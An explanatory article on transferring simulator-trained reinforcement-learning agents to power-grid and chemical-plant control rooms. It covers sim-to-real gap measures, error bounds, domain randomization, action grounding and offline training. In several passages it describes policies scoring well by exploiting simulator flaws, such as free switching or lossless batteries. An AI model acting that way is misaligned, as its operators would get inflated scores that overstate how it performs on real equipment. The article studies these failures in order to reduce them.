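# Transfer of simulator-trained AI agents to operational control rooms, and the interface fidelity it requires

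## Control rooms, simulators and the agents trained in them

A control room is where people supervise and operate a power grid, a process plant or an airspace through a computer control system. Researchers and grid companies are training AI agents to do part of this work. These agents repeatedly receive data about the grid or plant and choose actions on it. Most learn in simulators because they learn by trial and error, and an error on a live transmission grid can cut power to a region. An agent that does well in the simulator may do worse in the control room, partly because real equipment behaves differently from its simulated counterpart. The control system between the agent and the equipment also contributes, since a simulator may copy its data, commands, timing and error responses closely, loosely or not at all.

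### From measurement to command

A transmission control centre gets its data from substations, where instruments measure voltages, power flows and switch positions. A SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects these readings, typically every few seconds, and sends remote commands back to the substations. Because some readings arrive late or are wrong, the energy management system (EMS), the software grid operators use to estimate the state of the network and plan control actions, computes the set of voltages and flows that best fits all the readings. Operators act on this estimate, and the EMS also uses it to calculate what would happen if a line or a generator failed.

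*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three constraints that grid operators must respect: every line stays within its thermal limit, voltages stay in a safe range, and generation matches load. If one line carries too much power, the operator can order generators to change their output (redispatching), which costs money. The operator can also change the network itself, by disconnecting a line or by splitting a substation so that its lines no longer all meet at one point. Changing the network costs almost nothing, but nobody can direct power from a particular generator to a particular customer, and the flow that leaves one line shifts to other lines.

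Some equipment acts automatically, much faster than an operator could. Protection relays disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous, and controllers at the power stations correct small frequency errors.

A process plant has the same layers under other names. In a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket, for example, thermometers and flow meters send readings to a distributed control system (DCS), which runs the plant's control loops and operator screens. One loop compares the reactor's temperature with a target, called the setpoint, and opens or closes the coolant valve to bring the temperature to that target. The operator changes the setpoint and watches the alarms, but rarely adjusts the valve directly. A separate safety system cuts off the reactor's feed if the temperature passes a hard limit, regardless of the operator's commands.

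An agent that takes over the operator's job would write setpoints too, and its decisions would reach the valve only through a loop it does not control. This arrangement is familiar in robotics. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes layers of low-level control that filter a command, limit how fast it can change and cap its size. Vendors often restrict access to these layers, and general-purpose robot simulators leave them out.

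### What the simulators were built for

Grid2Op is the standard research environment for grid agents. RTE, the operator of the French transmission grid, provides it as an open-source Python package, mainly for Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that RTE launched in 2019. Time usually advances in five-minute steps. Grid2Op is meant mainly for decisions that a human operator could make today, about once a minute, rather than for fast automatic control. A separate solver computes the flows on the grid, so a researcher can train on a quick, rough solver and switch to an accurate one later.

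Beyond the physics, the package also models operating limits and disruptions. It limits each generator's minimum and maximum output and how fast that output can change. It schedules maintenance, takes lines out of service without warning and disconnects lines that stay overloaded for too long. By default, an agent may change one substation and one line per step, and must then wait before changing the same element again. If an agent breaks these rules, the environment replaces its action with "do nothing". If the agent requests a faster change in output than a generator can deliver, the environment reduces the requested change.

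For the move to a control room, the simulation's omissions matter more than what it includes. Van der Sar and colleagues point out that the competition environment handles voltage and the balance between generation and load. This leaves the agent only thermal limits, one of the three constraints that operators manage. The agent usually receives the complete state of the grid directly, not through a SCADA system or state estimator. Every competition so far has given each substation two busbars (the conductors to which its lines connect), but the number varies in real substations. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built on seven Grid2Op grids, treats switching as virtually free because it only involves activating a remote switch, although real breakers wear out with use. Grid2Op's documentation describes it as a research testbed that has not been tested in production.

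Utilities use operator training simulators to rehearse emergencies with their staff, so the software has to look and respond like the real control room. NREL's *Control Room of the Future*, a project at a US national energy laboratory, builds on a commercial training simulator, the Dispatch Training Simulator, which replicates EMS operations. NREL runs it on a model of the whole western North American grid. Unlike Grid2Op in its default form, it can emulate the loss of communication between the control room and individual power plants, and show how that affects SCADA, state estimation and automatic generation control.

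The drawback is that training simulators can be slow, since human trainees learn from a few dozen scenarios and can work through them in real time. In one set of experiments, van der Sar and colleagues trained each agent for 500,000 interactions with Grid2Op, which is nearly five years of grid time at five minutes per interaction. A training simulator that cannot run much faster than real time is therefore nearly useless for producing an agent, though it is useful for testing a finished one.

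A digital twin is a simulator of one real system, kept up to date with data from it. NREL plans to combine digital twins with machine learning in a "virtual operator assistant", and its platform already turns live and historical EMS data into updated models of the grid. Training an agent on a twin instead of a generic network removes a large source of error. But the updates usually cover the grid itself, such as line ratings, which lines are in service and how much each town consumes, and they don't make the simulator reproduce interface problems such as a command that times out.

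### How a policy learns, and how a language model differs

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a policy by letting it act and rewarding good outcomes. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent turns what it observes into an action. On a grid, training goes roughly like this:

1. The simulator starts an episode, for instance a month of winter demand with one line out for maintenance, and passes the agent an observation: line loadings, generator outputs, the current connections in each substation.
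2. The policy assigns a probability to each available action, and the agent draws one. At the start the choices are close to random.
3. The simulator computes the state of the grid five minutes later and returns a reward, which might be higher the more spare capacity the lines have.
4. After a batch of steps, the learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions which led to better results than expected become more probable.
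5. The cycle repeats until the score stops rising. Engineers then usually freeze the weights, and the frozen policy is what they connect to something real.

The quantity that training pushes up is the expected sum of discounted rewards,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and five-minute steps, a reward one hour away keeps about 89% of its weight and a reward one day away about 6%.

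This procedure does not separate facts about power grids from defects in the simulator, because both change the reward that the algorithm optimises. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can score very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors and corner cases. For example, if the simulator does not penalise switching, a policy loses no reward by switching at every opportunity.

Simulated scores also depend heavily on which disturbances the simulation includes, so a completion rate means little without that information. Van der Sar and colleagues combined the best design choices from their earlier experiments, and the resulting agent completed 94.0% of episodes on a small 14-bus test grid, against 78.6% for their baseline RL agent. They then added an opponent that disconnects lines and trained agents for that setting. None completed an episode, and the best combination of design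 choices survived 8.6% of the steps. The researchers think this opponent may be too harsh.

Some agents also need the simulator after training. One of the two winners of the 2019 competition used its neural network to shortlist actions, simulated each of them, and took the one with the best result. In a control room, such an agent would need a simulator of the live grid running beside it, and errors in that simulator would directly affect every decision.

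A language-model agent, by contrast, is trained mostly on text and has usually had no practice on the grid or plant in question. At run time it receives instructions, a description of the situation and a list of software tools. It writes text, which surrounding software converts into a database query, a simulation run or a command. The simulator then serves mainly as a test bench or as one of the tools. The RL agents of van der Sar and colleagues took two to four milliseconds per decision, while a language model that reasons through several tool calls can take seconds or minutes. One answer is to split the work between a slow controller and a fast one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, a survey of radio-network control by Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), describes a framework with a language model as network operator, where the slow controller issues strategic guidance and the faster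 one reacts to events.

### Two ways to measure the gap

The sim-to-real gap is the performance a policy loses when it moves from the simulator to the live system. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write it as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi),$$

where $\psi$ is any measure of performance, provided that engineers calibrate it and apply it identically on both sides. Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute value of this difference and call it the performance gap. They reserve "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments, which exists whether or not any policy suffers from it.

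Theoretical work often uses a different quantity under the same name. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) compares the simulator-trained policy with the best possible policy on the real system, and the simulated score drops out altogether. For scores where higher is better, this shortfall is

$$S(\pi) = \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi),$$

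with $\pi^*$ the best real-world policy.

The two can rank a pair of policies differently. In an invented example, the score is the percentage of line overloads that an agent clears within fifteen minutes, and the best policy on the real grid would clear 82%.

| Policy | Score in simulator | Score on real grid | Gap $G$ | Shortfall $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 80 | 15 | 2 |
| B | 78 | 77 | 1 | 5 |

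Policy A is the better controller despite its much larger gap, which arose because its simulator overstated its performance. Policy B performs almost exactly as it did in simulation but clears fewer overloads. $G$ matters to a safety reviewer who must decide whether to trust simulated results. A grid company choosing between the two policies should compare their real scores, and look at $S$ if it wants to know how much room for improvement remains.

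*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) gives an identity that connects the two measures. Write $\pi_s$ for the best policy in the simulator and $\pi$ for the policy that training actually produced. Then

$$S(\pi) = \big[\psi_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi_s)\big] - G(\pi_s) + \big[\psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi_s) - \psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big] + G(\pi).$$

The gap appears twice, with opposite signs. If the simulator inflates every policy's score by the same fifteen points, the two terms cancel and the inflation doesn't affect the choice of policy. The remaining loss comes from optimizing for the wrong system and from better policies that training failed to find.

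The same work bounds the shortfall by $4H^2\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ plus a term for imperfect training, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ limits the simulator's error at each step. The bound therefore grows quickly with episode length. A day of five-minute steps has $H = 288$, and if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can collect more than 288. Once $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ passes 1/1152, or about 0.09%, the bound exceeds that total and guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and real policies can do far better. Aljalbout and colleagues hold that exact replication is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy can be robust to the differences. According to *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025), in systems with randomness a simulator that predicts better does not necessarily yield a policy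 that performs better.

In practice nobody knows $\pi^*$ for a national grid, so experimenters substitute the best policy they can get. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), a benchmark for AI-controlled connected devices, compares its simulator-trained agent with agents trained on real inputs and on the full real system, which reached normalized scores of about 0.65 and 0.49, respectively. The simulator-trained agent did not transfer effectively to either setting. Such a reference agent usually can't be trained on a live grid or plant, for the same reason that people train in simulators, so the performance of the existing operators has to stand in for it.

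### Where the loss comes from

Da and colleagues sort the causes by the part of the RL problem they affect: observation, action, transition or reward. Observations differ when the live data are less complete than the simulated data, or have different noise or resolution. For example, a grid agent trained on every line's exact loading may receive an estimate that is ten seconds old and missing two substations. Actions differ when the simulator and the real equipment handle commands differently. The simulator may offer coarser options, or instantly apply a command that takes time in reality. Transitions differ when the real system responds differently to the same action in the same state, such as a reactor that heats up faster than the simulated one. Rewards differ when the designer's measure of success, developed in the simulator, omits something that matters in reality, such as breaker wear.

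The categories overlap. A delayed command can be classed as an action difference or, judged by its effect on the next state, as a transition difference. Da and colleagues list system effects under both.

For control rooms, the distinction between physical and interface fidelity is at least as useful. Physical fidelity is how closely the simulator's equations reproduce how the real equipment behaves. Interface fidelity is how closely the simulator's data, commands, timing and error responses match those of the live control system. Transition differences mostly concern physical fidelity, while observation and action differences mostly concern interface fidelity.

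When an agent orders a breaker to open, physics determines where the power flows afterwards, and the interface determines everything else. The control system may reject the order because a maintenance crew has tagged the breaker. The order is then not an admissible action, meaning one that is both physically possible and permitted by the control system at that moment. The order may also time out, leaving the agent uncertain whether the breaker moved, or the breaker may open but appear closed on the screen until the next round of measurements. The decision window, the time between reading the system's state and committing to an action, is also part of the interface. Grid2Op waits for the agent to answer before it advances to the next step, but a real grid keeps changing. The delay hardly matters for a policy that needs three milliseconds, but it matters a good deal for a language model that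 needs a minute.

A simulator can have high physical fidelity but low interface fidelity, as when an accurate power-flow solver returns perfect data instantly. Aljalbout and colleagues report that in robotics, even small software mismatches, such as a different control rate, a missing filter or an unmodelled safety check, can cause unexpected behaviour and degrade performance. Robots' control loops run much faster than those in control rooms, so the finding may not carry over directly. But a control room has more software and more people between decision and equipment, so there could be more places for mismatches to arise.

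### What "deployed" can mean

An agent described as "deployed" in a control room can be operating under any of three arrangements. In shadow mode, the agent runs on live data, but nobody carries out its actions. This exposes the agent to real measurements, with their gaps and delays, but does not show what its actions would have done, because the grid responds only to the operators' decisions. After the agent and the operators first disagree, the agent receives data from a situation that its own actions would not have produced.

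In advisory mode, the agent recommends and a person decides. Good results therefore depend on both, and an operator who discards bad suggestions can make a mediocre agent look sound. It helps if the agent can signal when it may be unable to handle a situation. In Grid2Op, the agent can raise an alert for a line at each step, meaning that it expects to lose control of the grid within a set time (an hour in the documentation's example) if that line fails. If the line does fail and the agent keeps control, it earns 1 point if it had raised no alert and loses 1 if it had. If it loses control, it earns 2 points if it had raised an alert and loses 10 if it had not.

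In closed loop, the control system carries out the agent's actions without a person approving each one. Operators may still watch and take over, and the protection relays and local loops keep running underneath. Of the three arrangements, only this one lets engineers measure $\psi_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ directly for the agent alone. In shadow mode, they must estimate it with a model of what would have happened if the agent had acted, which brings a simulator and its errors back into the calculation.

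## Errors in the simulated physics

Even carefully maintained simulation models of real grids contain errors. *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy* (Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual causes: parameters that have changed over the years, control software that manufacturers keep proprietary, and new equipment, such as inverters and large data centres, that the model represents poorly. It cites reports by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation of oscillations on real grids that the simulation models did not reproduce. An agent trained on such a model practises on a slightly different grid from the one it will control. How much this harms its performance depends on how long the errors build up and whether the policy benefited from them during training.

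### How small errors accumulate

The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It compares the value of a fixed policy on the real system with its value in the simulator. The value $V(s)$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards when the policy starts in state $s$. The lemma assumes that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and that, at every state, the simulator's expected reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$ and its probabilities for the next state by at most $\epsilon_P$ in total variation. Total variation is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so $\epsilon_P = 0.001$ means that the simulator puts at most a thousandth of the probability on the wrong next states.

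Write $P$ and $R$ for the real transition probabilities and rewards under the policy, and put hats on the simulator's versions. A state's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so $V = R + \gamma P V$ and $\hat V = \hat R + \gamma \hat P \hat V$. Subtracting one from the other, and adding and subtracting $\gamma \hat P V$, gives

$$V - \hat V = (R - \hat R) + \gamma (P - \hat P) V + \gamma \hat P (V - \hat V).$$

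The reward term is at most $\epsilon_R$. In the middle term, moving a share $\epsilon_P$ of the probability can change the expected value by at most $\epsilon_P$ times the distance between the worst possible value, 0, and the best, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The last term is the same difference in value one step later, so it is at most $\gamma\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest difference at any state. Hence

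$$\Delta \le \epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The transition error is divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$ because a wrong next state affects all later rewards and the simulator can repeat the error at every step.

If $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and the simulated rewards are exact, no policy can be worth more than 100. With $\epsilon_P = 0.001$, the lemma allows a policy's simulated and real values to differ by $0.99 \times 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9$. With $\epsilon_P = 0.01$ it allows a difference of 99, which makes the bound useless, because a policy with a perfect simulated score might be worth 1 in reality.

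Part of this pessimism comes from the method of proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion lets the simulator misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They track how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap. At least a fraction $1-\epsilon_P$ of the overlap survives each step, which for $R_{\max} = 1$ leads to

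$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_P)}.$$

In the example, this bound gives 9.0 instead of 9.9, and 49.7 instead of 99. No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it exactly. In their case, one system stays in a good state forever, while the other has a probability $\epsilon_P$ at each step of entering a state that gives no reward and has no exit. The equivalent for a grid would be a simulator that leaves out a rare and irreversible collapse. Most modelling errors are milder. If a line carries 3% more power than the simulator predicted, the next measurement shows it and the agent can respond.

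The lemma also uses the largest error at any state, including states the policy never reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that averages the transition error over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. Under this version, errors in simulating a grid restart after a blackout matter little for a policy that only manages ordinary congestion.

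Episode length matters most. For an episode of $H$ steps without discounting, the classical bound on the loss from transition errors is $\epsilon_P H(H-1)/2$. At $\epsilon_P = 0.01$, a five-step task can lose up to 0.1 out of 5, or 2%. Over a day of 288 steps, even the tight version of the bound allows a loss of 194 out of 288, or 67%.

### Why training finds the errors

Training compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated score, which favours policies whose scores the simulator has inflated. Suppose ten policies would each score 80 on the real grid, and each simulated score is independently 5 points too high or 5 too low with equal probability. The simulator is right on average, but the best simulated score will be 85 unless all ten errors are negative, which has a probability of about one in a thousand.

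Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\xi$ for the physical parameters and $\hat J_n$ for the average score over $n$ sampled simulators, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] \ \ge\ \max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big].$$

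The left side is the score that an optimiser reports on average, and the right side is the best average score that any policy truly achieves. The inequality holds even when the parameter errors average to zero, so unbiased measurements of a plant do not remove the problem.

Inflated scores harm the choice of policy only when they rank a worse policy above a better one. Lobel and Parr show that the simulator's top-scoring policy can fall short of the policy that performs best in reality by at most twice the bound on the scoring error for a single policy. The factor of two arises because the chosen policy's score may be too high and the better policy's score too low.

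Engineers usually fit a simulator by minimising its average prediction error on recorded data. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that this is the wrong target, because a policy can learn to return again and again to one badly modelled transition. A model that is 99% accurate on average can still fail there. They propose choosing the simulator $\hat M$ by

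$$\min_{\hat M}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\big|,$$

where $M$ is the real system. One algorithm searches for the policy whose value the simulator misjudges most, and another corrects the simulator. The search turns out to be an ordinary RL problem in which the reward is an estimate of the model's one-step error, so engineers can use standard training methods to look for exploitable mistakes. In experiments on continuous control tasks, this cut prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best real performance. The corrections need real data from wherever the search leads, though, and on a live grid that may be a state that operators work hard to avoid.

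### Voltage control on inaccurate grid models

Power-grid experiments show how much of this theoretical loss occurs on a concrete task. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues at New Mexico State University and the grid operator ISO New England trained agents to bring voltages back within 95% to 105% of nominal. In each episode, the agent adjusts voltage setpoints until every voltage is back in range or it runs out of attempts.

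The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the training model's line impedances, which determine how much the voltage changes along a line for a given current. One set of agents trained on the exact model, two sets trained with an error on a single line (8% for one set, 20% for the other), and a fourth trained with random errors of up to 20% in either direction on all lines. The researchers then tested all the agents on the accurate model, which stood in for the real grid. On a synthetic 200-bus network (a bus is a node of the grid), the agents trained on faulty models still corrected the voltages, usually in a single action. When the researchers added power losses to the reward, losses rose for these agents, but they still controlled the voltages.

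Several features of this task make it tolerant of errors in the model. An episode lasts one or two steps, so errors have almost no time to accumulate. The target is a band, so a setpoint that is slightly off usually still brings the voltage inside it. Raising a generator's voltage also tends to raise the voltages around it whether a line's impedance is 20% higher or lower than the model's, so the agent's adjustment is usually in the right direction. If it falls short, the agent can read the new voltages and act again. Minimizing losses is less tolerant because it has no target band. The lowest-loss combination of setpoints depends on the same impedances that the training model had wrong, and any deviation from it increases losses.

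The team also tested line outages, which change the layout of the network. They used ISO New England's model, which has about 21,000 buses, and reduced it to about 1,200 by merging buses connected only through breakers. They trained an agent with 20 outages of one or two elements and tested it on ten outages it had not seen. It restored the voltages in one action in all 5,000 test scenarios. In some of the earlier outage tests, the disconnection itself had fixed the problem before the agent acted, so the agent was not responsible for every success in those tests.

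All of these tests were simulated. The impedance errors appeared only on the 200-bus network and a smaller 14-bus one, and Shi and colleagues report none in the outage tests on the ISO New England model. The tests leave open how an agent copes with a wrong model and an unfamiliar outage at the same time on a grid of realistic size.

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, a German study by Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026), found much less tolerance of model error. It used the layout of a real local grid with invented future data for heat pumps, electric cars and solar panels. The controller first classifies each situation as a violation or not, and an RL policy then curtails generation or demand as little as possible. The controller can monitor and control only 10% of the buses. With an accurate model, it reduced the total size of the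 violations by 98.9%, and realistic sensor noise barely changed that. When it was trained on a model in which each line parameter had a random error with a standard deviation of 5%, the reduction fell to 79.6%, the cases with a remaining violation rose from 60 to 301, and the share of violations that the classifier missed rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

These errors were mostly smaller than the 20% that the American agents tolerated. The most likely reason this controller tolerated less is that it observes only a tenth of the grid and must infer the rest from relationships it learned in the simulator, so a wrong model impairs both its detection of problems and its response to them. The instruction to curtail as little as possible also keeps voltages close to the limit, where a small error can determine whether a violation remains. The faulty model happened to show higher minimum voltages than the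 real one, so the policy learned to curtail too little. Most of the remaining violations were small, and Hoppe and colleagues consider the controller potentially useful if operators add model validation and safeguards.

### Losses that the simulator leaves out

An omitted loss always has the same sign, so an agent can exploit it in simulation at every opportunity, whereas random impedance errors can partly cancel across a network. For example, an agent might charge a battery with 10 kWh bought at 20 cents per kWh and use it to supply a house later, when electricity costs 24 cents per kWh. A simulator with a lossless battery records a gain of 40 cents. If the real battery returns only 80% of the energy, the 8 kWh it supplies replace purchases worth €1.92, and the cycle loses 8 cents. A policy trained in that simulator will repeat the trade whenever prices differ slightly. If the charge sensor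 also reads too high, the agent will plan to use energy that the battery does not hold.

In *Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance* (2025), a study from the German research institute fortiss, Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon report that controllers trained in idealised simulators fail on real networks because of mismatches of this kind. They combine two remedies. During training, a classifier estimates whether each transition could have come from the target system, and the agent loses reward for actions that lead to unlikely ones. A separate network, trained on data from scheduled operation, removes noise and systematic errors from the sensor readings before the policy receives them.

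On a microgrid with a solar module, a load and a battery, the combined method saved up to 2.6% of energy costs at a battery efficiency of 80%, 17.5% at 65% and 10.2% at 50%, and kept voltages within limits. The target system appears to have been a simulation itself, since the tests used three preset efficiencies and ten random seeds. The saving may be smaller at 50% than at 65% because storage rarely pays when half the energy is lost. The method penalises suspicious transitions, so it is probably better at removing false opportunities than at revealing real ones that the simulator lacks.

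### Fitting parameters to data

The most direct remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. In system identification, engineers record how the real system responds to a known input, replay that input in the simulator and adjust the simulator's parameters until the two responses agree. They then check the fitted model against recordings they held back, and train the agent on it.

Fitting a simulator's parameters assumes that its equations have the right form and only the numbers are wrong. If a battery model has no loss term, fitting will distort some other parameter to compensate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), an agent trained in a digital twin controlled a real home's heating without further training. One of the main discrepancies between the twin and the home was heat from sunlight, which the twin could not reproduce accurately.

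The recordings must also contain enough variation. Data from a grid under steady load contain little information about how its generators damp oscillations, and *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) warns that parameter updates go wrong when the policy does not excite the system sufficiently. Obtaining better data can require dedicated measurement campaigns, a drawback that *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) notes for particle accelerators. Training on a single, more accurate model can improve the policy's performance, but the policy also specialises in that model and can still exploit its remaining errors.

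### Domain randomization

Domain randomization trains the policy on many versions of the simulator without making the simulator more accurate. Engineers choose which uncertain parameters to vary and set a range for each. At the start of every episode, the simulator draws new values, which the policy does not observe. Training maximizes the average score over all the draws, so an exploit that works only for one value of a line's impedance earns little. A policy with memory can also infer from the system's recent responses which version it is controlling.

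*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) gives conditions under which domain randomization provably works. If the set of simulators is finite or sufficiently smooth, the performance gap between the trained policy and the best policy for the real system grows more slowly than the length of the episode. The guarantee holds only if the real system is in that set. For example, if the simulators omit battery losses, randomizing every impedance does not correct the error unless battery efficiency is also randomized.

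Training on a finite number of simulator draws still leaves some optimisation bias, and Muratore and colleagues estimate this bias to decide when to stop training. They draw new simulators, optimise new policies for them and measure how much these outperform the candidate policy. If the advantage is small, the candidate has not overfitted to its own draws. Policies trained this way balanced a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart, both on physical equipment, with no further training.

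Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, measured the trade-off for a heating controller that adjusts a thermostat's setpoint. They randomized 25 parameters of the building, the heat pump and its low-level controller, and compared the resulting agent with a similar one trained on a single fixed building. They scored the agents on a combination of energy, comfort and strain on the equipment.

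| Test | Reference controller | Cost of the randomized agent relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed training building | Agent without randomization | 8.7% higher |
| A building with different dynamics | Agent without randomization | 51.4% lower |
| The same different building | Optimiser with an exact model | 46.6% higher |

Randomization took little effort and gave some protection against model errors, but an exact model helped much more where one existed. According to Boitel and Zhang, the policy overfits if the randomization range is too narrow, and training becomes unstable if it is too broad. Their method widens the range as the policy improves and penalizes implausible combinations, such as a heat pump with an impossible efficiency. Da and colleagues describe similar gradual schemes in robotics.

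That comparison was simulated, which is normal for the field. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of the RL studies of building control had reached a real building. Two groups of accelerator physicists have gone further. They varied magnet strengths, beam properties and noise in training, and their policies ran on real accelerators with little or no adjustment.

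A policy that transfers well may still perform badly at first. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management via Policy Transfer*, Bley and Peric (2025) moved agents from a model house to one with different insulation, heat storage and solar capacity. They compared domain randomization with prioritized level replay, which generally trains agents more often on the scenarios where they have most left to learn. The agents eventually beat a rule-based controller on cost and comfort, and the replay method gave the best balance, but all of them ran up significantly higher costs in their first winter. A household can absorb that expense, but a transmission operator could not accept an equivalent period of poor control.

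Policies trained on randomized simulations are also often too cautious, because one policy has to work for every version of the system. *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) notes this problem in robots. On a grid, such caution might mean paying generators to change their output when the real lines had spare capacity.

### Learned corrections

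When engineers don't know what is wrong with the simulator, they can train a neural network to predict its error. Mukherjee and colleagues keep the operator's physics model and add a correction:

$$\hat x_{k+1} = \mathcal{S}_{\text{op}}(\hat x_k) + \mathcal{R}_\theta(\mathcal{W}_k).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}_{\text{op}}$ is one step of the operator's simulation, and the network $\mathcal{R}_\theta$ uses a window of recent data, $\mathcal{W}_k$, to estimate the remaining error. Its training data come from replaying each disturbance in the operator's model and subtracting the simulated response from the recorded one.

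The researchers tested this on a 68-bus benchmark, using a second simulation with less inertia and weaker damping to stand in for the actual grid. After training on 1,000 ten-second examples, three kinds of neural network reduced the prediction error by 86% to 88%. When the researchers changed the grid again and supplied 50 new examples, their most accurate neural network at first failed to follow the new oscillation frequencies, so they had to add a small trainable module and retune how the network represents time.

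On a real grid, the method needs synchronised recordings of sufficiently large disturbances. The simulation must also start from the same power flows, network layout and control settings as the grid, because the correction would treat any mismatch as an error in the simulated physics. A correction learned in one operating regime may fail in another. The correction was learned from sudden changes in load, so an agent in training that switches lines or moves setpoints would take it beyond the conditions it had learned from. The experiments measured prediction and did not train a control policy.

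Grounded action transformation corrects the simulator from the outside, by changing the actions that it receives. It works as follows:

1. Engineers run the current policy on the real system and record each state, action and next state.
2. From these records they train a forward model $f$, which predicts the next state that the real system would reach.
3. From simulator runs they train an inverse model $h$, which finds the action that would produce a given transition in the simulator.
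4. Training resumes in the simulator, but whenever the policy chooses an action $a$ in state $s$, the simulator executes $\hat a = h(s, f(s,a))$ instead.
5. The improved policy goes back to the real system, and the cycle can repeat.

Suppose an agent orders a battery to charge with 10 kWh, but the real battery would store only 8. The forward model predicts the 8 kWh, the inverse model calculates that a lossless simulated battery needs an order of 8 kWh to match it, and the simulator carries out that order. The policy then trains on the real change in charge. The reward must still count the full 10 kWh as energy used, or it will again omit the loss.

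Grounded action transformation works only if some action in the simulator reproduces the real transition. If a simulated reactor cannot overheat, no substitute action will make it do so. The original method also predicts a single next state. *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2020) presents it as suited to deterministic systems, and a grid with wind farms is not deterministic. In *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Karnan, Desai and colleagues (2020) found the original method unreliable for policies built from complex neural networks. They obtained better transfer between simulated robots by training the correction itself with reinforcement learning.

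The method has also been applied to traffic signals, a case closer to infrastructure, where it is difficult to scale. A single correction for a whole city captures how junctions affect each other but becomes harder to learn as the number of junctions grows, while a separate correction for each junction ignores its neighbours. In *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control*, Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025) give each junction its own correction but include data from nearby junctions. They report a smaller sim-to-real gap on several road networks, though they used a simulation of bad weather to stand in for real streets.

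For a control room, step 1 is the main obstacle because it requires running an unfinished policy on live equipment. Operators' records could supply the forward model instead, but only for the kinds of action operators have taken.

### Training on operating logs

Offline RL trains the agent on a fixed set of plant records instead of a simulator. Each record contains a state, the action that operators or existing controllers took, a measure of the result and the next state. The algorithm estimates the long-term value of each action in each state and derives a policy from these estimates, without trying anything on the plant. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) favours this approach for chemical processes, which are hard to simulate realistically.

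The plant's records reflect real physics, but only for conditions in which it has operated. *HOFLON* (2025), a study of plant start-ups and product changes, identifies the central difficulty as estimating the value of state-action combinations missing from the historical data. If operators have always cut the feed before a reactor reached 180 degrees, the logs have no data on what happens at 185. The algorithm will still estimate the value of actions there, and if it overestimates one enough to rank it highest, the policy will choose that action. This is the same optimisation bias, but the errors are in a learned value function instead of a simulator. Common countermeasures penalise actions that depart from the data, which keeps the policy close to existing practice and limits how much it can improve.

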